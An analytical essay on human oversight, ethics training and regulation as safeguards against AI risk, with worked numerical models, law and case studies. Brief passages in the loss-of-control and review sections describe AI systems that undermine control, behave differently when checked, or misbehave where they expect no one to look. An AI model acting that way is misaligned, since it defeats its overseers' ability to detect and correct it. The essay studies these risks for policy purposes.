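# Human oversight, ethics training for engineers and regulation as answers to AI risk, and where each falls short

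## The three proposals and what each assumes

Discussions of AI risk often propose three safeguards. Human oversight gives a person the job of checking what an AI system does and the power to stop it. Ethics training teaches the people who build AI systems to recognise and avoid harm. Regulation places legal duties on the organisations that make or use these systems, with penalties for failing to meet them.

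With human oversight, a bank's software might score a loan application and recommend refusal, but a loan officer must confirm the refusal before the letter goes out. Ethics training might be one or two sessions of a university machine learning course, in which a philosopher teaches fairness in lending, with a graded assignment. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is an example of regulation. Under its rules for "high-risk" systems, a company that wants to sell credit-scoring software must first identify the foreseeable risks to people's safety and rights, test the software and document the results.

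The proposals overlap. The AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty, and *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum essay on the limits of that duty, points out that Article 4 of the Act also requires AI literacy. So if human review works badly, the regulation that relies on it works less well too.

### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a decision and acts on it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, as the loan officer does. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A bank's fraud software works this way if it blocks suspicious card payments at once while an analyst follows the alerts and can unblock a card. A human over the loop does not follow individual decisions. This may be a manager or committee that decides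 whether the bank uses the software, sets its limits, reviews its record every few months and can withdraw it.

Writers use these terms loosely, particularly the last. Some treat "over the loop" as a synonym for "on the loop", and in 2019 the EU's expert group on AI called the most distant position "human in command". "Reviewer" is the general word for the person assigned to check a system's output or actions, whatever their job title.

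The positions differ mainly in how much time the reviewer has. The loan officer reviews an application before any decision takes effect, which protects the applicant but slows the bank. The fraud analyst has to notice a mistake after the customer's card has been declined. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, concentrates on oversight while a system is running, because an operator can then still intervene before the output does harm. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) counts oversight as "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This definition is demanding because a bank can't prove it has met it with an organisation chart and has to measure what the loan officer changes.

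### Human review in law and politics

The legal idea is older than modern AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile. The EU generalised the principle in 1995 and later carried it into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

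A human can therefore intervene before the decision or, on request, after it. The article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so a bank that places a loan officer between the software and the applicant may escape it. This gives the bank a reason to appoint one whether or not the officer changes any decisions. Regulators have tried to close that gap. The World Economic Forum essay explains that they do not accept a token review and expect a reviewer with the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

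In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article from a right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Europe's data protection authorities wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A draft compromise among member states then dropped the change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the digital rights network EDRi. The original wording remains in force in the EU, while the UK has replaced it with new Articles 22A to 22D, as the legal reference page *Automated individual decision-making* notes.

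Article 14 of the AI Act starts from the design of the system instead of the rights of the person affected. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to build high-risk systems so that "they can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people assigned to oversight must be in a position to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
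- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Under a separate article, an organisation using a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. All these duties start on 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit scoring, after a delay that Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*.

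The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risk, but the five items concern what the reviewer is able to do. None of them sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A loan officer with a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working override button could still confirm every mistaken refusal.

The idea has spread well beyond Europe. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, included human oversight in its 2019 AI Principles, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) calls a human in the loop the default answer to government use of AI in the United States. Spatola finds it in both the White House's policy framework and state rules on human review, and worries that policymakers "may confuse human presence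 with human judgment".

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to support the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), lists four guardrails for an international agreement. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The list combines oversight with regulation but does not include ethics training for engineers.

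Presidents Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen eleven days earlier. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, afterwards described an agreement on military AI in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. These differ greatly, because a commander who approves an operation once and then lets software choose the targets satisfies the second but not the first. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", with no mention of military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as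 Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Human control seems easier to endorse than binding rules. The same week, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Where ethics teaching and technology rules come from

Ethics teaching for engineers grew out of professional codes. American engineering societies wrote theirs in the early twentieth century, and the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists, adopted its first guidelines on professional conduct in 1966. These codes have less force in software than in medicine because most programmers need no licence, so a society can expel a member but cannot stop that person from working.

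From about 2000, ABET, which accredits engineering and computing programmes in the United States, expected engineering graduates to understand their professional and ethical responsibilities. Many departments met this requirement by adding a separate ethics course, which students could easily see as outside their own field. To address this problem, some universities teach short ethics modules inside technical courses, an approach called embedded ethics. Harvard began a well-known embedded ethics programme in 2017, with philosophers and computer scientists preparing the modules together.

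Technology regulation has mostly followed disasters. The US Congress passed rules for steamboats in 1838, after a series of boiler explosions, and had to strengthen them in 1852. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The AI Act takes its procedures from European product safety law, in which a maker assesses a product against set requirements before it goes on sale.

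Much AI regulation is meant to take effect before the equivalent disaster. It therefore faces the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge: a technology is easiest to steer before its effects are known and hardest to steer once they are.

### The assumptions

Human oversight assumes that the reviewer can see errors and stop them. Two rates measure how well a reviewer does this. The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose the bank's software gets 50 loan decisions wrong in every 1,000. A conscientious officer with a detection rate of 40 percent corrects 20 of them. If the officer also wrongly changes 2 percent of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 19 new errors, and the bank ends up with 49 wrong decisions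 instead of 50.

Reviewers need time and skill to see an error, and authority to stop it. The skill may fade. The World Economic Forum essay argues that people stay competent to judge a task by doing it, and that they stop doing it when the machine takes over. Even reviewers who can override a system may hold back, the EDPS notes, because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Others lack that authority. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

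Ethics training depends on two assumptions, and its defenders tend to argue only for the first. The first is that harm comes from engineers' ignorance or indifference, so a better-informed engineer builds a better system. This is plausible for some harms. An engineer who doesn't know that a postcode can stand in for ethnicity may well put postcodes into a credit model. The second assumption is that engineers can act on what they learn. Removing postcodes may make the model less accurate, and then the decision belongs to a product manager with a revenue target, even if a course has taught the engineer to notice the problem.

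Regulation assumes that lawmakers can know what to require and that somebody can enforce it. Much of the knowledge lawmakers need is held by the companies. The World Economic Forum essay points out that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the largest AI models, must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. The essay attributes this to a shortage of competence elsewhere, not to a conspiracy. Still, it is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it is meant to restrain. Enforcement needs inspectors, access and penalties large enough to matter, and a legislature can pass a strict law without providing any of these.

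### Four kinds of risk

"AI risk" covers several different things, and a safeguard that works for one may be useless for another.

The simplest failure is ordinary error, where the system gets a case wrong without anyone intending it, as when a symptom checker misses a heart attack. Reviewers have the best chance of catching this kind of failure, because the mistake is often visible in a single case.

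A system discriminates when it treats members of one group worse than others without good reason. This is often hard to see in a single case, because each refusal can look defensible on its own. A loan officer who reads twenty files a day is unlikely to notice that the software turns down one group 50 percent more often than another with the same repayment record. Finding that pattern requires comparing thousands of decisions, which is a job for a person over the loop or an auditor required by law.

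Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to run a fraud or break into a computer network. Human oversight does not prevent this when the human in the loop is the one misusing the system. Ethics training for engineers does not reach the criminal either, though it may lead an engineer to anticipate the crime. The remaining option is to limit what a model will do and who has access to it, which regulation can require.

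Loss of control occurs when people can no longer direct or stop a highly capable system. A House of Lords Library briefing, drawing on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, distinguishes two forms. In the passive form, people stop exercising proper oversight, perhaps because they have come to trust the system or can't follow its decisions. In the active form, the system works to undermine control. Loss of control challenges the assumptions behind all three proposals. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November 2026 in which the heads of the UK's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If they are right, well-meaning engineers don't know how to ensure this, and lawmakers can't simply require it. Human reviewers may also be checking a system that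 behaves differently when it detects a check.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments can establish that a safeguard must fail under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. Researchers can measure failure in experiments because they control when the machine errs. In one experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. However, radiologists in an experiment know they are being watched and have no patient waiting. Field records, such as a bank's log of overrides, come from real work with real stakes. They show how often officers overrule the software and much less often whether they were right to, since nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Surveys and interviews can reveal what logs leave out, such as an engineer's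 decision to keep quiet, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. A compliance audit can establish that a company never published a legally required assessment, but not whether publishing it would have prevented harm. Policy studies address that question by comparing outcomes before and after a rule, or between places with and without it, though it is hard to separate the rule's effects from those of other changes at the same time. Case reports of accidents give the most detail on how a safeguard broke down. They are a poor guide to frequency because errors that reviewers catch seldom lead to an inquiry.

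## What theory predicts about each safeguard

In the loan example above, a conscientious officer's review removed only one of the bank's 50 errors. This result follows from a simple condition that a bank could work out before it appoints a reviewer.

### When review lowers errors

Let p stand for the system's error rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false override rate. Suppose also that each case has only two possible answers, so that changing a wrong decision makes it right and changing a right one makes it wrong. After review, the error rate is

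p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Review lowers errors only if the errors the reviewer corrects, p·d, outnumber the correct decisions the reviewer changes to wrong ones, (1 − p)·f.

If software makes 10,000 loan decisions with an error rate of 2 percent, it gets 200 wrong and 9,800 right. A loan officer who detects half of the errors corrects 100 of them. If the officer also wrongly overrides 2 percent of the correct decisions, that adds 196 errors, and the total rises from 200 to 296. If the officer wrongly overrides only 0.5 percent, that adds 49, and the total falls to 149. In this example, review reduces errors only if the officer wrongly overrides less than about 1 percent of correct decisions.

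The officer's overrides must be right more often than wrong. The bank can check this only when the officer turns a refusal into a loan, because it later sees whether the customer repays.

Counting errors treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose software clears 10,000 medical scans, 200 of which show a cancer. A radiologist with the weaker officer's rates (50 percent and 2 percent) finds 100 of the cancers and recalls 196 healthy people for more tests. Errors go up, but most people would still want the review. If missing an error does harm A and overturning a correct decision does harm B, review reduces total harm when p·d·A exceeds (1 − p)·f·B. In this example, it does so if a missed cancer is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary recall, and it is surely far worse than that. In other cases, overturning a correct decision can do more harm than missing an error, as when a judge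 jails a defendant whom the software had correctly marked as safe to release.

The reviewer also needs 833 hours to check 10,000 cases at five minutes each, or a little over eight hours for each of the 100 errors caught.

### Caution and skill

Overriding less often helps the officer who does harm only a little, because an officer who makes fewer false overrides also tends to detect fewer errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem in signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The central distinction in signal detection theory is between how well someone can tell errors from correct outputs (sensitivity) and how readily they raise an alarm (the criterion). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives sensitivity as z(d) − z(f), where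 d is the detection rate, f is the false override rate, and z turns a rate into the matching point on a standard bell curve.

The officer with a 50 percent detection rate and a 2 percent false override rate has a sensitivity of about 2.05. If this officer becomes more cautious and cuts false overrides to 0.5 percent, the detection rate drops to about 30 percent, and the bank ends up with 189 errors rather than 149. The lowest total this officer can reach is just under 180, by overriding so rarely that four in five errors go through. To reach 149, the officer would need a sensitivity of about 2.58, which requires more skill or better information.

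Rewards can make reviewers too suspicious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a test rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors people catch, and proposes mixing in statements that are surprising but true. A bank would have the same problem if it praised its officers for every mistake they found.

### Why a better system is harder to check

In the table, the better officer's rates stay fixed at 50 percent detection and 0.5 percent false overrides, and only the quality of the software changes.

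| Software's error rate | Errors in 10,000 before review | Errors after review | Highest false override rate at which review still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 545 | 5.6% |
| 2% | 200 | 149 | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 75 | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 55 | 0.05% |

The same officer nearly halves the number of errors when the software is poor, but increases it more than fivefold when the software is excellent. In practice the rates won't stay fixed. Reviewers of a very reliable system may stop overriding it, which keeps them from adding errors but makes their review a formality.

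Even sensible people have reason to check an AI system's work less as its error rate falls. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then choose how hard to check the result. Checking takes effort and helps only when the system has made a mistake, so its value shrinks in proportion to the error rate. With the functions and payoffs of the paper's main illustration, a worker of middling ability does best to check hard enough to catch about 58 percent of errors when the system errs 35 percent of the time, and about 21 percent when it errs 10 percent of the time. Below an error rate of 6.25 percent, the worker does best not to check at all. These results don't depend on the worker being lazy or biased. The model also assumes that checking never spoils a correct answer, which favors reviewers.

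It can be rational for people to accept answers from a machine that is less accurate than they are. *When Thinking Pays Off* by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) models a person who receives a reward for a correct decision and a penalty for a wrong one, and who spends effort only when working the case out alone. This person does best to accept the system's answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds the person's own chance minus effort ÷ (reward + penalty). If the reward and penalty are each 1 and the effort is 0.2, an officer who would be right 90 percent of the time does best to accept software that is right 81 percent of the time. The paper proposes a bonus for correct independent work, equal to the effort divided by the person's chance of success. In theory this removes the incentive to defer to a less accurate system, but an employer would have to know the effort and the chance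 of success for each kind of case.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that accepting more of an AI system's advice improves results when the system is more accurate than the human reviewer, and can worsen them when the reviewer is more accurate. A reviewer who doesn't know which is more accurate can't tell how much advice to accept. An alternative is to have the reviewer and the system judge each case independently and then combine their answers.

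### Where review can still work

Review can still reduce errors, but this suggests that reviewing every decision is often a mistake. Suppose the bank can flag 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions as doubtful, and 120 of the 200 errors are among them. The weaker officer raised errors to 296 by checking every file. If the same officer checks only the flagged files, a tenth of the total, 60 errors are corrected and about 18 correct decisions are wrongly changed, so errors fall from 200 to 158.

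*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) develops this idea of using human effort only on selected cases. The approach requires estimates of how likely the algorithm and the human each are to be wrong on a given case, and the gains depend heavily on how good these estimates are. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studies the related problem of how an analyst should choose which AI predictions to compare with human answers. In simulations, its targeted method needed up to 22.7 percent fewer human answers than spreading them evenly, but in a real survey with 68 tasks it needed only up to 4.5 percent fewer.

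A flag also can't help with errors that look like correct decisions. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer can catch an error only if the relevant information reaches them and they notice it and interpret it correctly. To act on it, they also need authority, skill and a workable way to intervene. Weakness in any of these lowers d, so a bank that hides the applicant's income from its officers wastes the training it gives them. The framework also adds slower layers of oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many decisions, such as bias against one group, and compliance officers enforce legal duties.

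The model treats the detection rate d as an average over all errors, which is reasonable when errors are accidents. But a highly capable system that works against its overseers would misbehave where it expects nobody to look, so a 90 percent detection rate for accidental errors would offer little assurance. Speed is another obstacle, and Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact.

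### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge saw much of this in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits more than forty years ago. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator must then do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, and also watch the machine.

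Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails.

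Taking over from an automated system is harder still. Manual skills fade without practice (deskilling), and an operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Some operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of this. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, and the alarm usually means that something unusual has gone wrong. The first operators of an automated plant at least have skills from earlier manual work, but their successors never learned them.

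A company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge calls this checking "an impossible task". If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what standard a human should use to accept or reject them.

That conclusion is too strong for work that is much easier to check than to do. A lawyer who could never have found an obscure precedent can look up whether it exists. The conclusion holds fully for predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, because the reviewer has no answer to look up and can only make their own guess.

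Bainbridge proposes that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where a shutdown is cheap and safe, it should be automatic. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use a method and pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice, but few organisations automate in order to spend more on staff. The paper ends by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. This suggests that oversight should work better for the loan officer with a file on the desk than for the fraud analyst watching a stream of alerts.

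### Who takes the blame

A reviewer can have little influence on outcomes and still carry full responsibility for them. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to estimate how much a human contributes to what a human-machine system does, with autonomous weapons as the example. It finds that the human share is often low even when the human performs major functions, and concludes that a general policy of keeping humans in the loop is misleading. The model assumes full knowledge of how the person and the machine behave, which no army has, so it is better suited to comparing designs than to judging a particular operator.

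The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the press blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong. Plant managers had also left a recurrent fault in the pipes unrepaired.

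Elish does not claim that this always happens. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the software and its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known of the fault, and the public heard of it only after months of inquiry. Scapegoating is more likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which the operator visibly had some chance to act. The concept concerns public perceptions more than court judgments, and a handful of cases cannot show how common the pattern is. Still, if a reviewer's signature shifts the blame from the vendor to the reviewer, the vendor has less reason to reduce p.

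*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) extends the argument to law. Green collected 41 policy documents and sorted them by what they asked of humans. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input, though none of those seven precisely defined "meaningful".

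Green argues that these policies have two flaws. Most evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies require of them. And because the policies appear to solve the problem, they make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms that they should have improved or rejected. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a score predicting reoffending when they set a sentence, provided that they used their discretion. It upheld the sentence at issue because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score has no purpose unless it is allowed to change sentences, and that if it does change them, courts need a better safeguard than the judge's discretion.

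Green proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. An agency must first justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be prohibited. Where a decision needs a lot of individual judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. Where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the decision should rest mainly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement could make things worse, as in the lower rows of the table above. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must show by experiment that they can, testing first with members of the public and then with the officials who will oversee it. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's case and can reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments may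 not use until the council approves it.

In the terms used here, Green wants agencies to measure d and f before they rely on them. This would bring the law closer to the EDPS's demand for a positive effect on outcomes. At an error rate of 2 percent, however, an agency needs 2,500 decisions with known right answers to see how its reviewers handle 50 errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a checklist is simple but may be ineffective, while proper tests in every setting take a lot of resources.

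The case against human review may also be less complete than Green suggests. Ten of the 41 documents concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare, so the counts describe this collection rather than laws worldwide. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed and cites operators who did identify automated systems' errors. However good an agency's written justification is, someone still has to look at the file to notice that the software has confused two applicants with the same name.

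### Ethics training as a chain

Ethics training acts earlier in the process, when engineers might keep p low. In *Moral Development* (1986), the American psychologist James Rest described four things that must happen before a person acts well. The person must notice that a situation raises a moral issue, judge what would be right, want to do it more than the alternatives, and carry it through despite obstacles.

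Suppose an engineer building a credit model has a 60 percent chance of noticing that postcodes may stand in for ethnicity, then a 70 percent chance of judging correctly what to do, a 50 percent chance of wanting to do it despite some personal sacrifice, and a 40 percent chance of succeeding. Multiplying these invented numbers gives an 8.4 percent chance of completing all four steps. An excellent course that raised noticing and judging to 90 percent each would lift the result to 16.2 percent, and even a perfect course could not lift it above 20 percent. A protected channel for raising concerns that doubled the chance of succeeding to 80 percent would lift the result to 16.8 percent without any training. The course and the channel together would lift it to 32.4 percent, so each helps more when the other is in place.

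The four parts influence one another, and Rest did not intend them as a strict sequence. For example, an engineer who expects to lose an argument may stop noticing problems. Training might also improve motivation, though that is harder to teach in two sessions than the link between postcodes and ethnicity.

A team is more likely than a single engineer to produce a warning. If five engineers each have an independent 8.4 percent chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is about 36 percent, and after the excellent course it is about 59 percent. This is probably the best theoretical argument for ethics training, since only one person needs to speak up. But the calculation assumes the engineers act independently, and five people with the same manager and deadline tend to keep quiet together.

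In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt explains why good intentions may count for less in AI than in medicine. Medical ethics also rests on a few broad principles, but doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty. They also have a long professional history from which to learn what a good doctor does, tested ways to turn principles into practice, and regulators who can end a career. AI developers largely lack all of these. A developer's duty is to an employer, whose interests may conflict with those of the people the system affects, and "fairness" can mean several incompatible things until someone chooses a formula. Mittelstadt still sees a role for ethics, and recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems and paying more attention to the ethics of organisations than to that of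 individuals.

Even if ethics training leads an engineer to object, the company can replace them. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973: George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job in weapons research that he finds abhorrent, or leave it to someone who would pursue it with more zeal. Williams thought that George's integrity could justify refusing, though his refusal would not stop the research. Suppose half of all engineers would refuse to build a certain system, and the company can ask five of them. The chance that all five refuse is about 3 percent. If 90 percent would refuse, it is 59 percent. Ethics training therefore seems better suited to producing warnings, which take only one person, than to stopping a project, which requires nearly everyone to refuse. It could backfire if the most scrupulous engineers resign and leave the work to the rest. Replacing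 a specialist takes time, however, and some are so scarce that a few refusals would delay a project by months.

Engineers also cannot act on a harm that nobody can foresee. Douer and Meyer note that developers of machine learning systems may be unable to predict everything these systems will do, because their internal workings are opaque. No course makes engineers more likely to notice a behaviour that appears only after release. A course could still teach them to test for surprises and to plan for withdrawing a product, though this is closer to safety engineering than to moral philosophy.

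Defenders of professional ethics have a good reply to the objection that an engineer who refuses can simply be replaced. In many places a large building cannot lawfully go ahead until a licensed engineer has signed the structural plans. An engineer who signs a dangerous plan may lose the licence and face a lawsuit. If one engineer refuses, the developer can look for another, but the replacement has the same duty and runs the same risk. The law has changed the last two links in Rest's chain for all of these engineers, because they have a stronger motive to refuse and their refusal can affect whether the building goes ahead.

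Whether a mandatory signature would work for AI depends on what it certifies. A structural engineer can calculate loads and compare them with an accepted code. AI engineers have no comparable way to show that a general-purpose model will behave safely, and until they do, requiring a signature could turn the engineer into another moral crumple zone. The requirement looks more promising for narrow questions with agreed tests, such as whether a credit model meets a stated limit on the difference in error rates between groups.

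### Rules made too early or too late

Sign-off works because the law backs it, but lawmakers risk acting too early or too late. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Acting late is hard because by then companies have invested in the product and customers depend on it.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) describes the same trade-off in current AI policy, where early or strict rules risk stifling innovation and late or lenient ones risk preventable harm. O'Keefe and Frazier place themselves on opposite sides of that debate, which makes their joint account of the costs more useful. California estimated the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. Quality requirements add an estimated 23 percent to the price of concrete in American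 nuclear plants and 41 percent to that of steel. These figures show that a premature rule can be expensive, but they don't establish that the rules were mistakes, because they leave out whatever harm the rules prevented.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. That is sensible for credit scoring, where a lender can switch off a bad model, but it helps less with loss of control over AI, where the worry is that nobody could reverse the outcome.

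Knowing what to require isn't enough if the affected industry writes the rule. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seek out regulation and usually get it designed for their own benefit. They can do this because each company has far more at stake than each member of the public. A rule that saved 100 million people €10 each and cost five companies €100 million each would be worth having, since the public would gain €1 billion and the companies would lose €500 million. But each company would have good reason to spend millions on lobbying against it, while hardly anyone would give up an evening to save €10.

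Regulatory capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. A large company may welcome a fixed compliance cost of €2 million, which is trivial for a company with revenue of €10 billion but ruinous for a start-up with €5 million. This flexibility weakens the theory, because an observer who counts both lenient and strict rules as signs of capture can find it in any rule. A better test is whether a rule departs from the public interest in a direction the industry pushed for.

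Regulators often cannot measure risk directly, so they use stand-ins such as compute thresholds, which are legal triggers based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, and it is much harder to dispute than a claim about danger.

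Computation predicts risk less well as methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years, far below the threshold. Cheaper chips also bring more ordinary models above it. A threshold thus has its own versions of d and f, and both get worse if nobody updates it. It also misses abilities that a model gains after training, for instance when it gets more time to reason about each question. A threshold therefore works better as a first filter for choosing which models to examine than as a definition of danger. The AI Act allows for this, because the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

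Companies can also avoid a rule by moving. If a rule applies where a company develops its models, and complying costs €30 million while relocating costs €10 million, the company has a reason to leave. Governments that foresee this may weaken their rules to keep the company. The incentive to move largely disappears if the rule applies to everything sold in a market, because a company that earns €200 million there will pay €30 million to stay in it, wherever its offices are. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of European rules by this route the "Brussels effect". Rules of this kind protect European customers from bad products, but do little about a dangerous model that someone builds elsewhere and never offers for sale in Europe.

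### When a company obeys

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Under this theory, a company that cares only about money complies when compliance costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught.

Suppose proper testing of a hiring system costs €2 million and the penalty for skipping it is €15 million. The regulator has a 20 percent chance of inspecting the company, a 50 percent chance of finding the violation if it does, and a 50 percent chance of then successfully enforcing the penalty. The combined chance is 5 percent, so the expected penalty is €750,000 and the company saves money by breaking the law. Complying would be cheaper if the combined chance rose above 13.3 percent or the penalty rose above €40 million. Under the AI Act, the maximum penalty for most violations is €15 million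 or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3 percent is €300 million. If regulators imposed that maximum, even a 5 percent chance of paying it would outweigh the cost of testing.

Many real companies obey because their lawyers tell them to, or because a scandal would cost more than the fine, so the condition probably understates compliance. It also ignores the common practice of complying only on paper. An inspector can easily see whether a company has a risk assessment on file, but can much less easily tell whether anyone did the work behind it. If the document costs €50,000 and the real testing costs €2 million, the cheapest way to pass an inspection is to produce only the document. Human oversight has the same problem, because a company can prove that it has appointed a reviewer far more cheaply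 than it can prove that the reviewer catches errors.

Raising a penalty adds no deterrence once it exceeds what a company is worth. A start-up worth €50 million can't lose more than €50 million, even if its product might do €5 billion of damage. For the worst cases of loss of control, a penalty afterwards may be no deterrent at all.

### Four replies

Defenders of regulation have answers to these objections, and each answer brings a new difficulty.

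Adaptive rules respond to the Collingridge dilemma and to proxies that drift from what they were meant to measure. A legislature can set the aim, let a regulator revise the technical details, and attach an expiry date so that a bad rule lapses unless someone renews it. However, this creates uncertainty for companies, and every revision gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules.

With licensing, a company may not sell a product until a regulator approves it. This changes the deterrence calculation because a company that fails to satisfy the regulator loses all its sales instead of running a small risk of a fine. But the regulator, like any reviewer, can approve dangerous products and reject safe ones, and established companies may like a slow process that keeps newcomers out.

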